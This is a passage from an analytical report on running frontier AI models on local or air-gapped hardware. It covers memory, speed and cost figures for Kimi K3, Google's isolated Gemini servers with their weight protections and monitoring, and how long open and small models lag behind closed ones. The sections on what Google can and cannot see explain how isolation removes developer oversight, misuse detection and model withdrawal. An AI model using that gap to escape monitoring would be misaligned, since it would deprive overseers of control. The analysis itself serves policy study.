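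A smaller NVIDIA desktop machine, the DGX Spark, has 128 GB of memory. On Moonshot AI's discussion page, one user recommends a cluster of 16 Sparks as the best way for a small organization to run K3, and puts the cost at a little over $100,000 and the power at up to 2,500 W. The cluster's combined 2 TB of memory would hold the weights, but the user gives no measured speed.

The Spark does arithmetic faster than the previous Mac Studio but has less memory bandwidth. Willison gives the Spark 100 trillion operations per second and 273 GB per second of bandwidth, compared with 26 trillion and 819 GB per second for the Mac. The company EXO therefore used a Spark to process the prompt and a Mac to generate the answer, and sent the cache from one to the other over an ordinary network cable. The M5 generation has much faster arithmetic, so a new Mac benefits less from being paired with a Spark.

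### Four Macs running K3

K3 has already run on desktop machines without streaming from a drive. MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster* describes a demonstration by Alex Ziskind, who tests hardware for AI. Ziskind connected four Mac Studios, each with 512 GB of memory, using six cables so that every machine had a direct link to every other. Apple has since discontinued these previous-generation machines.

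The version of K3 that Ziskind used kept all 896 experts and took up about 817 GB, or 2.3 bits per weight. Four such Macs have 2,048 GB in total, enough for the official 4-bit download with nearly 490 GB to spare. Ziskind may have used the heavier compression to gain speed, since it halves the data each token needs. The demonstration therefore shows how fast a 2-bit K3 runs on this hardware, not how well the full K3 performs there.

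The software split every layer of the model into four equal parts, one for each machine. The machines all worked on the same token at once and combined their partial results before moving on. The model's dimensions have to divide evenly, so the method works with two, four or eight machines but not with three. The machines used 800 GB of memory in total, between 177 and 215 GB each.

The cluster processed prompts at 238 tokens per second and generated about 14.7 tokens per second. Ten thousand tokens of reasoning would take about 11 minutes, compared with more than eight hours on the laptop that streamed K3 from its drive. A 20,000-token prompt would take 84 seconds, compared with about twelve hours on the laptop.

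If memory bandwidth were the only limit, the four machines could generate far more than 14.7 tokens per second. At 819 GB per second each, they can read the about 30 GB of active weights more than 100 times per second. Some of the shortfall may come from layers that the compressed version keeps at higher precision. The links between the machines are another likely cause. K3 has 93 layers, according to the cloud company Lambda, and splitting a model this way usually requires two exchanges per layer. At 14.7 tokens per second, that makes more than 2,700 exchanges every second, each with a short delay. Apple (2026) also reports that four of its new machines run a model only up to three times as fast as one.

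Ziskind had the cluster build a web application from a detailed description. It took about four hours, while a cloud service took about 15 minutes. The cloud service used GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, so the comparison reflects differences between the models as well as the machines. MindStudio describes the two applications as comparable, which is encouraging for 2-bit K3, though the test covered only one task.

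Four of the new Mac Studios would fit on a bookshelf and draw at most 1,920 W, slightly more than one American household circuit normally supplies.

### Cars, robots and drones

Computers inside other products vary widely. At the high end, NVIDIA's Jetson Thor module for robots has 128 GB of memory, enough for a model of about 180 billion parameters at 4 bits. Its memory bandwidth limits its speed, so it suits a mixture-of-experts model with few active parameters much better than the dense 31-billion-parameter Gemma, which ran at 8.8 tokens per second on a module with the same amount of memory. Most embedded computers are much smaller, closer to the boards that Renney and colleagues tested.

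The owner of an embedded computer usually can't add memory. Manufacturers choose the amount when they design the product, and they solder the chips next to the processor because this saves space and power and the connections survive vibration. A few unused gigabytes cost little in one robot but a great deal across a million cars, so manufacturers have a strong incentive to fit only what the planned software needs, plus some margin for updates.

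That software is also already using the memory. A car's computer has to hold camera images, maps and the networks that recognize other vehicles, and it can't unload them to run a language model. Even the M5Stack module, which is made for language models, gives only about 3 GB of its 4 GB to the accelerator and the rest to the main processor. Renney and colleagues say a major benefit of accelerators is that they leave the main processor free for sensors and communications, since one board often has several jobs.

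Energy is less of an obstacle for small models. Renney and colleagues cite drone batteries that store 90 to 260 watt-hours per kilogram. At the upper figure, a one-kilogram battery could run the Jetson Orin Nano for 20 hours if the drone stayed on the ground, since flying uses far more power than the computer does. A Mac Studio, which still could not hold K3, would empty the same battery in about half an hour at full power.

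A manufacturer can build a bigger computer into a product. A truck or a ship, for example, has room and power for a full server. A server installed in a vehicle belongs with the other servers below.

### Ordinary servers

The most ordinary machine that can hold K3 is a general-purpose server with a lot of memory. Companies buy these servers to run databases or many virtual machines, neither of which requires an AI accelerator. Unlike the memory in a Mac or a robot, server memory comes in modules that plug into sockets, so the owner can add more.

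A current AMD server processor has 12 memory channels, so a two-processor server with a 96 GB module on each channel has 2,304 GB of memory. With 64 GB modules it has 1,536 GB, slightly too little for K3's download. Each channel transfers 51.2 GB per second with the fastest modules in the tests below, or 1,229 GB per second for the whole server. That is about the same bandwidth as one M5 Ultra Mac, but the server has more than four times the memory. In practice, each processor reads the other's memory more slowly than its own, so the software has to place the weights carefully.

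Mixture-of-experts models made such servers useful for AI. A dense model with hundreds of billions of parameters would be far too slow at this bandwidth. *KTransformers* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents software that divides the work between a server's CPU and a graphics card, much as on a gaming PC. LMSYS's *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (2025) reports that this approach can run a trillion-parameter model on a single machine with limited graphics memory.

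*KTransformers* found that earlier systems of this type lost time because the CPU was slow at the arithmetic and because the CPU and the graphics card spent too long waiting for each other. The system it introduced was much faster. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (2026) reports that KTransformers, running the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 at 4 bits, writes about 16 tokens per second and reads prompts at up to 500 tokens per second. An 8,000-token prompt therefore took around 20 seconds to read.

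Long prompts were still much slower than in the cloud. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU–GPU Hybrid Design* sets a target of 30 seconds before the first token and at least 20 tokens per second after that. Its new system streams the weights to consumer graphics cards while it reads the prompt, which raises the reading speed to 1,200 tokens per second. At that rate, a 32,000-token prompt takes about 27 seconds.

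A server can also work without a graphics card. One hobbyist tested a single 16-core AMD processor with 768 GB of memory. In *1T MoE Kimi-K2.5 CPU Inference*, the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 took up about 562 GB in one 4-bit format and 622 GB in another, so both fit. In *Why DeepSeek-V3.2 Appears Slower Than Kimi-K2.5*, the same type of machine read prompts at 50 to 100 tokens per second with a DeepSeek model and wrote at 14 to 15. That writing speed is about half of what the memory bandwidth would allow if the weights took up 4.5 bits each. The processor is rated at 320 W, according to *Why EPYC 9175F's 512MB L3 Cache Accelerates MoE Inference*.

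There is less evidence for K3 itself. *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* summarizes a user's report of running a 2-bit version on a machine with 768 GB of ordinary memory and two RTX 5090 cards. It read prompts at 50 to 70 tokens per second and generated output at 4. *Running the 2.8T Kimi-k3 Model Locally via llama.cpp* reports 0.23 tokens per second on another user's machine, which had 512 GB of memory and two workstation cards. The second machine was about 17 times slower, probably because it had a few hundred gigabytes less memory and had to read much of the model from a drive.

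By a rough calculation, the 2.3 TB server could generate at most about 10 tokens per second with the official 4-bit download, because it would have to read about 125 GB per token. The parameters that K3 uses for every token take up roughly 100 GB at 16 bits each, and the experts chosen for one token add about 25 GB.

Quantizing the shared parameters to about 4 bits would reduce them to about 27 GB, which would fit on one gaming card with a little space left for the cache. The card could read them in 15 milliseconds and the CPUs could read the experts in another 20, for a limit of about 28 tokens per second. The server would run the experts at their original precision and look like any other server in the rack. At half the limit, it would be about as fast as the four Macs.

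### Servers with eight accelerators

A single machine with eight data-center accelerators can run K3 fast. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, recommends eight NVIDIA B300 or eight AMD MI355X accelerators as the easiest set-up. Eight B300s have 2,304 GB of memory (288 GB each), which leaves about 740 GB after K3's weights are loaded. vLLM's developers still write that the model barely fits, because they have in mind a company that serves many customers at once, each with a long text in the cache. A single user would have plenty of space.

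Older accelerators have less memory, so the model needs more of them. vLLM's minimum for the previous B200 is 16, or two servers. Recipes for running Moonshot AI's model with SGLang, a rival program, require at least two servers with H200s or four with H100s. Three servers with 24 H100s in total could hold the weights, but an uneven split is awkward for the same reason as with three Macs.

vLLM measured 118 tokens per second for a single user on 16 accelerators of the B300 generation. A small additional model that guesses several tokens ahead raised this to 370. The guesses work better when the text is predictable: K3 accepted about 4.7 tokens per pass in coding tasks and 2.6 in creative writing. Even without the guesses, the speed is eight times that of the four Macs.

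These machines were designed for data centers, but a single one can run outside them. Google already supplies Gemini on servers of this class to customers with isolated networks. A DGX B300 needs about 14 kW, more than a typical home charger for an electric car, and cooling to match. An office building's server room can provide both with some preparation. An apartment would need electrical work first, and the noise would probably disturb the neighbors.

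### Memory prices

All of these machines became more expensive in 2026 because AI companies' demand for memory exceeded supply. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked chips. Tom's Hardware reports that this memory takes about three times as much manufacturing capacity as ordinary memory, so every wafer a factory switches to it removes a lot of ordinary memory from the market.

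Apple's prices show the effect. TechRadar reports that a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory cost $9,499 in March 2025. Apple withdrew that option in March 2026 and the 256 GB option by May, which left 96 GB as the maximum. The 512 GB option returned in the autumn with the new chip, at $22,299, and orders placed in early November had delivery dates up to a month away. The upgrade from 96 to 512 GB now costs $37.26 per gigabyte, up from $9.62.

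Four Macs with 512 GB therefore cost about $89,000 at list price, compared with $38,000 in 2025. For several months, nobody could buy them new from Apple. TechRadar's *Nvidia GB300 DGX station desktop PC goes on sale for almost $91,100* gives the price of Supermicro's version of the DGX Station as $92,887 before tax.

Server memory is harder to price. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* assumes $3 per gigabyte, which looks like a price from before the shortage. At that price, 2.3 TB would cost about $7,000. If server memory has risen as steeply as Apple's upgrades, the same amount now costs around $27,000. Most hobbyists couldn't afford a K3-capable server at that price, but a company, a university or a well-funded criminal group easily could. The shortage also doesn't affect servers that already have the memory, so a company that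 filled its database servers with memory in 2024 could run K3 on them today.

Tom's Hardware cites a forecast by the market research firm TrendForce that memory supply will not improve much before 2027 or 2028, when new factories open. Until then, makers of phones, cars and small boards have little reason to add memory their products don't strictly need, so the upper rows of the table will probably change slowly.

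The largest change announced for 2027 is in data center accelerators. In March 2025 NVIDIA presented Rubin Ultra, an accelerator with 1 TB of memory per package, planned for the second half of 2027. Two packages would hold K3. But NVIDIA designed them for racks that draw up to 600 kW, over 40 times as much as a DGX B300, so office server rooms will not have them soon. They may matter more indirectly, once data centers use them to replace their current eight-accelerator servers and sell the old ones.

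## Do frontier models already run on isolated hardware?

Anyone with a large enough isolated server can run an open-weight model such as K3 on it. A closed-weight model is harder to get, because its developer has to agree to install the weights on a customer's machine. A customer who managed to copy the weights could run the model indefinitely without paying, or pass it on.

In April 2025, Google announced that it would offer Gemini, its family of closed-weight models, on Google Distributed Cloud, which runs a version of Google's cloud service on computers at the customer's own site (Shirodkar, 2025, *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*). The product comes in a connected version, which keeps a permanent link to Google, and an air-gapped version, which has no link. Google worked with NVIDIA so that the models would run on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators. Customers could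 buy the machines through Google or from other suppliers.

TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* called Gemini the first proprietary frontier model that customers could run on their own premises. Google aimed it at banks, hospitals and government agencies with data that may not leave the building. Until then, they had to use open-weight models. In August 2025 Google released Gemini for the air-gapped version of its on-premises product, while the connected version was still in preview. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes an early user, the chief AI officer of Singapore's Home Team Science and Technology Agency.

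A smaller package followed in April 2026 from Cirrascale, a cloud company in San Diego. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), based on an interview with Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, reports that the company offers Gemini on a Dell server with eight NVIDIA accelerators, fully disconnected from the internet and from Google. Either Cirrascale or the customer owns the server, which can be housed in Cirrascale's data center or the customer's building. A Cirrascale press release (2026) confirms that Gemini can run air-gapped and includes a supportive statement from a Google vice president, but it mentions only Cirrascale's data centers. A server there may have no network connection, but a company that works with Google holds it.

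### Classified networks and other developers

The US government has authorized Google's air-gapped product for Secret and Top Secret work, according to Shirodkar. The authorization covers the platform and does not show which agencies, if any, run Gemini on it.

Less is public about other developers. TechTarget reported in April 2025 that Anthropic and OpenAI did not support on-premises use of their latest models. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, had no on-premises version of that service either. A year later Driggers predicted that other developers would soon follow Google. *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Google claimed only to be among the first large cloud providers to offer an air-gapped frontier model, so others may offer one too. Governments also have reasons not to disclose what runs on their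 classified networks, so a lack of announcements is weak evidence that no other frontier models run there.

### One server or four racks

Gemini can run on a single server. In documentation for the connected version, Google Cloud states that a deployment consists of one Dell server with eight NVIDIA H200 accelerators. The server weighs 113 kg and draws up to 11 kW.

The server's memory also puts a rough upper limit on the model's size. The documentation lists one supported model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the server's eight H200s have 1,128 GB of memory in total. If the whole model is held in that memory, as it almost certainly is for speed, it has at most about 1.1 trillion parameters at 8 bits each, or 2.2 trillion at 4 bits. The true number may be far lower, since the cache also needs space.

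Google seems to have reduced the size of the cache. The model's name in the documentation, "Gemini 2.5 Flash 128k", suggests a limit of about 128,000 tokens, whereas Shirodkar advertised that Gemini could analyze a million. A lower limit would let one server handle more users at once.

The air-gapped version appears to need much more hardware. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped frequently asked questions* lists a minimum of four racks for a production system and a price from $300,000 per month for an evaluation system. Customers cannot install the software on their own machines. Cirrascale's single server seems to contradict the four-rack minimum. The most likely explanation is that the four racks hold a complete cloud service, with storage, databases and management tools, and that the model needs only a small part of them. The page may also be older than Cirrascale's offer.

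Driggers is the main source for the claim that a customer can buy a single server with no link to Google. The claim that a single server has enough computing power is much more certain, because Google's documentation supports it. The connected version needs its link so that Google can supervise the machine, but the machine could produce text without the link.

### Keeping the weights from the customer

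A customer who keeps a server on site can open the case, remove the drives and log in as administrator. Encryption protects the model's weights while they are on a drive or traveling over a network. But the processor has to decrypt them to run the model, and on an ordinary server an administrator could then copy them from memory.

Google therefore runs Gemini inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. In the connected version, this is a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer inside the server. The processor encrypts that machine's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. The accelerators, which do most of the computation, also need protection because the weights are sent to them. Google names Intel's TDX as the technology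 for the main processors and NVIDIA's confidential computing for the accelerators. Google uses remote attestation, a signed report from the hardware, to check that the server is running the approved software.

The same barrier also protects the customer. Kumar's *NVIDIA and Google Partnership Gains Momentum* presents confidential computing as a way to keep users' prompts private and doesn't mention the weights. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*, the technology protects both "model weights and prompt data in use".

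Driggers described two further protections on Cirrascale's server. The first is that Gemini is stored only in volatile memory, which loses its contents without power. "As soon as the power is off, the model is gone," Driggers told VentureBeat. A thief who unplugged and stole the server would therefore not get the model.

If losing power erases the model, an accidental power failure would erase it too, and an air-gapped server cannot download it again. The customer may have to wait for Cirrascale to reload it, but it seems more likely that an encrypted copy stays on the drives and the power cut destroys only the readable version. Google's connected server, for example, has six drives, totaling 92 TB, that store data for the virtual machines running Gemini. A thief could not use an encrypted copy without the key, so the weights would still be safe, but it would be an exaggeration to call them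 "gone".

The second protection is against tampering. If someone violates the rules of the protected environment, the server shuts down and records a marker. It won't work again until it goes back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

VentureBeat concludes that nobody, including the customer, can extract the weights. The design is meant to prevent extraction, but the evidence comes from a company that sells the product, and the article cites no attempt by outsiders to break in. Google's willingness to put Gemini on such machines is better evidence because Google has the most to lose if the protection fails, though it may have decided that the business is worth some risk.

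### What Google can see

Google knows a great deal about the servers that run the connected version. Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* tells customers to provide a contact person, the server's service tag, the identifiers of its drives and a report on its hardware. A Google technician then visits to install the software. After that, the server exchanges data with Google for management, attestation and model downloads. The customer must also enable Google's logging, monitoring and metering services, so Google can probably tell how busy the server is.

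The required connections also include a "recitation check service", which Google lists without explanation. It presumably checks whether the model's answers repeat existing text. If so, some information about those answers may leave the site, even though the model runs locally.

If the server loses contact with Google for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines that run Gemini shut down until the connection returns, so a customer cannot avoid supervision by disconnecting the server.

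Google gets none of these signals from the air-gapped version, which Google Cloud's datasheet *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks* describes as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". Google still knows who bought the system, because it supplies the hardware and either runs the system itself or supports a trusted partner that does. Google's staff may learn a lot on site if they operate the system, but if a partner does, Google depends on what the partner reports.

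Google cannot remotely read the prompts on such a system or notice that somebody is using the model for a forbidden purpose. In its own cloud, it could look for suspicious patterns and close an account. The software on customers' premises includes filters for harmful content, but without a connection they cannot alert Google when they block something. The software also keeps audit logs that may well record misuse, but the customer controls access to them.

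Billing need not reveal much about use either. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* (2025) describes a flat license for each server, with no usage limits or tracking. Cirrascale offers flat, per-user and per-token pricing. Only per-token pricing requires measuring how much text the model handles, and a monthly total would show nothing about the content.

Isolation also makes it harder for a developer to correct or withdraw a model. If Google discovered that a version of Gemini was unusually helpful to criminals, it could replace it in its own cloud within hours, but an air-gapped copy stays unchanged until somebody updates it. Cirrascale's customers can connect briefly to Google over a private line to load a new version. For customers who are not allowed to connect at all, Cirrascale removes the server, erases it and delivers another with the new model. These swaps at least let the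 supplier confirm that the machine is still there and check it for tampering.

Google is planning another product that would give local operators more independence. In November 2026 it announced that it would bring Gemini to Google Cloud Dedicated, a service for European and other customers who want local control, according to *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026). A local partner runs most of the system and can keep it going for up to 12 months with no connection to Google. In extreme cases the partner can also refuse Google's updates. Google has not given a launch date for Gemini on this service, so we don't yet know whether the model will work for the full 12 months or stop sooner without attestation.

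Google has agreed to each of these installations and has a record of the customer, so someone who wanted to hide a copy of Gemini from Google would have to get the weights some other way.

### How old the isolated models are

In August 2025, Google released its first models for the air-gapped version, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro. 2.5 Pro had come out in March and was still Google's leading general model, so customers on isolated hardware had access to a model close to the frontier.

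They have not always been so close since. The most recent version is harder to establish for Cirrascale's server than for Google's own systems. Driggers called the server's model "full blown Gemini" with nothing missing, but neither VentureBeat nor Cirrascale gives a version number. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026), published the day of Cirrascale's announcement, says the "latest Gemini Flash models" were available to air-gapped customers and, in preview, to connected ones. Flash is Google's faster and cheaper line. *Build with Gemini 3 Flash, frontier intelligence that scales with you* (Kilpatrick, 2025) puts the price of Gemini 3 Flash at less than a quarter of that of 3 Pro. Driggers probably meant that Google had not cut the model down to fit the server, so it could still be a Flash model rather than Google's best.

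A cheaper line of models can still be very capable. Kilpatrick reports that Gemini 3 Flash beat 2.5 Pro, the best model of the previous generation, on many benchmarks. But customers benefit only if they get the newer model, and in June 2026 Google's documentation for the connected version still listed only 2.5 Flash. That page describes servers with H200s, so it may not cover the newer machines in Sambi's announcement.

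Lagonsin reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash was generally available on the air-gapped version by the end of October 2026, as were servers with eight B300s. Morange, in *What Google Cloud announced in AI this month*, dates the model to May. Google had since released two Gemini 3.8 models, which Deutscher (2026) covered in early September in *Google launches two Gemini 3.8 models with cutting-edge reasoning capabilities*. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon later that month and made it available to ordinary cloud customers in October. The air-gapped model was therefore about five months old and at least two generations behind.

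Memory may explain part of this delay, because a large model might not fit on one server. However, eight B300s have twice the memory of eight H200s, and Dell says its B300 server can work in clusters. Google also has to test each model on hardware that it cannot easily repair remotely, and it may prefer to keep its most valuable weights in its own data centers.

Isolated customers do not have to wait for Google, however. Its air-gapped platform also supports open-weight models, including Google's own Gemma and models from Mistral. A customer who buys an eight-B300 server without Google's software can install Kimi K3.1 Pro on it without paying Google a license fee, accepting a tamper lock or having a technician visit.

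## How long does frontier capability take to reach small machines?

People often confuse two delays. The open-weight lag is the time until somebody publishes weights as good as a given closed model, whatever hardware they need. The small-machine lag is the time until an equally good model fits on one consumer machine. A company that installs Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own server gets a model slightly behind the best closed ones, while someone with a gaming PC has to use a much smaller model that is further behind.

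### From closed to open-weight models

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of many tests into a Progress Index. On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led it with 368 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model with 337. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the first closed model to reach Kimi's score, Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, with 323 points, was 177 days behind.

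A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Raschka's figures for earlier models also give the lag on release day, when it is shortest: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over time. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

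"Not clearly better" is a lenient standard. Epoch recalculated the models' scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it won at least 5 percent of these comparisons. If catching up required a higher score, the lag would be six months.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best open-weight models are 4.4 months behind the best closed models, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. By that estimate, the closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long.

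### Why private tests show a longer lag

Open-weight models lag further behind closed models on private tests, whose questions are secret, than on public ones. Across 17 benchmarks in the first half of 2026, the lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, measured from when the first closed model passed a given score to when the first open-weight model did.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, found a similar pattern in GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scores 75 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 81. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scores 42 and GPT-5.5 scores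 78.

One explanation is that public questions end up in training data, or that developers tune their models to well-known tests. Another, which reflects less badly on developers, is that training tasks are easier to obtain for some kinds of work than for others. Much of today's training consists of practice on simulated tasks that software can grade. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, writes that the leading American companies pay enormous sums for new sets of tasks, and that their followers, often in China, buy them later at a steep discount. The followers can therefore keep up on familiar work such as coding, but Lambert expects them to struggle in fields like accounting and law, where the data is more private.

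Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose software may have faults that lower the scores. Such faults can't explain the PortBench result, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores. Secrecy may not fully explain the result either, because PortBench also seems to be harder, and hard tests separate strong models better than easy ones do.

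The choice of tests can change the measured lag by months. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and matches GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4 instead, a lag of 3.4 months. The estimates differ more for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is 2.2 months behind on the index but about 8 months behind according to CAISI (2026).

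For work unlike the public tests, six months or more is probably a better estimate of the lag than three. These figures all exclude unreleased closed models.

### From the frontier to one gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated the small-machine lag for NVIDIA's gaming cards. It first calculated the largest model each card could hold at about 4 bits per weight, with room for the cache and other software. The limit was about 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. Epoch then fitted one line to the best scores of models within these limits and another to the best scores of any model, and measured the average gap between the lines in months.

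The lag was 6.3 months on the Intelligence Index, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) and 7.4 on GPQA Diamond. The index included the other two tests, so these three results overlap. On LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, the lag was 12.4 months.

Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open-weight models to specific benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than benchmarks suggest. The LM Arena result is consistent with this, although votes also reflect what people like to read.

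The 40-billion limit assumed a text of only 8,000 tokens. Epoch notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens of output, which would more than double the cache and leave room for only about 25 billion parameters. Newer designs have largely solved this problem. For example, 20,000 tokens take up 1.3 GB at the cache size given earlier for Qwen3.6-27B.

More recent scores allow a rough update. Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)* ranks models of up to 40 billion parameters, the same limit Epoch used for the RTX 5090. Alibaba's Qwen4 35B A3B and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini share first place with 300 points on the Progress Index. By Raschka's dates, Claude Fable 5 had reached 323 points in early June, so the best small models were at least six months behind in December.

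Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which is roughly level with the two leaders, gives an upper estimate of the lag. It was one point behind GLM-5.2 in August, according to *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026). If GLM-5.2 matches GPT-5.4, which came out in March, the best small models were nine or ten months behind in December, still within the 6 to 12 months that Epoch found in 2025.

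### Two years of models on one laptop

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that could fit in the memory of the most expensive MacBook Pro and generate at least 5 tokens per second. From May 2024 to May 2026, the laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 GB, while the best score on the Intelligence Index rose from 10 (Llama 3 70B) to 47 (DeepSeek V4 Flash). The article describes this as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months.

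The index can't support that claim. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes it as a weighted average of different tests, so a model that scores 40 is not twice as intelligent as one that scores 20. The scores also depend on which tests are in the index. Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 in August, while Inkling 2 Mini, which scores about the same on the Progress Index, scored 20 in November (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Harder tests had presumably replaced the old ones in between.

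At the article's rate, the score would reach 102 by May 2027, above the scale's maximum of 100. The article predicts about 75, which doesn't follow from that rate. The scores come from full-precision models on servers. The article estimates that a 4-bit copy on the laptop would score 1 to 3 points lower, and the DeepSeek model, which needs about 2 bits per weight to fit, would lose slightly more.

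The index can still show which of two models does better on the same tests, which is all that's needed to measure a lag in months. The laptop series is good evidence that an unchanged machine became much more useful in two years, but it isn't a sound basis for projecting a growth rate.

### Why small machines improve

Nearly all of the laptop's gain in scores came from better models, not better hardware. Its memory bandwidth rose by about half, which made models run faster.

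Distillation accounts for some of it. In Epoch's data, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47 on GPQA Diamond in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released a version of that model trained to imitate its much larger R1, and it scored 62 with the same number of parameters. Distillation may also help the largest open-weight models keep up. The Decoder reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Lambert thinks that people who focus on distillation overlook how much training tasks matter. Distillation requires an existing model to imitate, so a developer that relies on it will usually remain behind the frontier.

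Better training also teaches small models to reason at length before they answer. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, Qwen 3.8 27B scores 262 on the Progress Index without reasoning and 303 at its highest reasoning setting. That 41-point gain is larger than the 31-point gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2.

Reasoning takes time, especially on slow hardware. A gaming card that generates 90 tokens per second needs about two minutes for 10,000 tokens of reasoning. A robotics module that generates 8.8 tokens per second needs 19 minutes, which is too long for a robot that has to decide what to do next.

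Mixture-of-experts models benefit a MacBook Pro more than a gaming card, which is limited by memory capacity rather than bandwidth. In 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which has 117 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active, generated 40 to 60 tokens per second on a MacBook Pro, compared with 8 to 12 for dense models with 70 billion parameters. The model also raised the laptop's best score from 14 to 33, though better training must have contributed.

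Quantization saves memory, but developers can't repeat the gain many times because each weight has only so many bits to remove. Future progress at a fixed memory size will have to come mostly from training and new designs.

### The densing law

The "densing law" puts a number on how fast models shrink. It comes from an article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, summarizes. The law concerns a model's capability density:

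*density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score ÷ parameters the model actually has*

A model with 10 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 20 billion has a density of 2. Among 51 open-weight models, the highest density doubled about every 3.5 months. If that continues, the number of parameters needed for a given score halves in the same time:

*parameters needed after t months = parameters needed now × 2^(−t/3.5)*

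After a year, a model could be about eleven times smaller and perform as well.

In some of Epoch's data, models shrink as fast as the law predicts, or faster. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model from January 2025 scored 62 on GPQA Diamond and 74 on MMLU-Pro. In May the company released a distilled 8-billion-parameter model that scored 61 and 74 on the same benchmarks. That is a fourfold reduction in size in four months, whereas the law predicts a little over twofold.

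The evidence against the law comes mainly from factual knowledge. On Li's test of obscure facts, described earlier, models of the same size showed almost no improvement over nearly three years, while the law would predict a large one. The density study used five public tests of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. It tested base models, which had not yet had the training that makes a model useful as an assistant or agent.

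The two findings are compatible if skills can be compressed much further than facts. A comparison in Osman's article fits this explanation. Qwen3.6-27B beats the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on some coding tests, but the larger model does better on several tests of knowledge and reasoning.

The law also can't hold for long. If it held for five years, a model as capable as GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, would need only about 5 million, few enough to fit on two floppy disks. The trend will have to slow well before then, but it could continue for another year or two on some skills.

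### Who gains from better efficiency

Small machines can improve quickly without catching up with large ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance requires less computing power, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that everyone gets more from the computing power they already have, so those with the most can reach levels that nobody has reached before.

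This argument is about training, but it also applies to running models. Suppose a new method halves the number of parameters needed for any given ability. The owner of an RTX 5090 can then run a 40-billion-parameter model that performs as well as an 80-billion-parameter model did before. A company running a 2.8-trillion-parameter model can use the same method to get the performance of a 5.6-trillion-parameter one. Both improve, and the company's lead stays the same.

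A government worried about a particular ability should therefore pay more attention to the access effect. The measured lags suggest that an ability that appears in a closed model today will be on gaming PCs in roughly 6 to 12 months, even if the best closed models have improved further by then. The delay gives the developer and the government some time to prepare if they notice the ability when it first appears.

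The gap can also close completely on tasks with a maximum score. On one of CAISI's tests of high school competition mathematics, GLM-5.2 scores 98.6 and GPT-5.5 scores the maximum of 100, so no model can beat GLM-5.2 by more than 1.4 points.

### Will GLM-5.2's abilities fit on a gaming card by late 2027?

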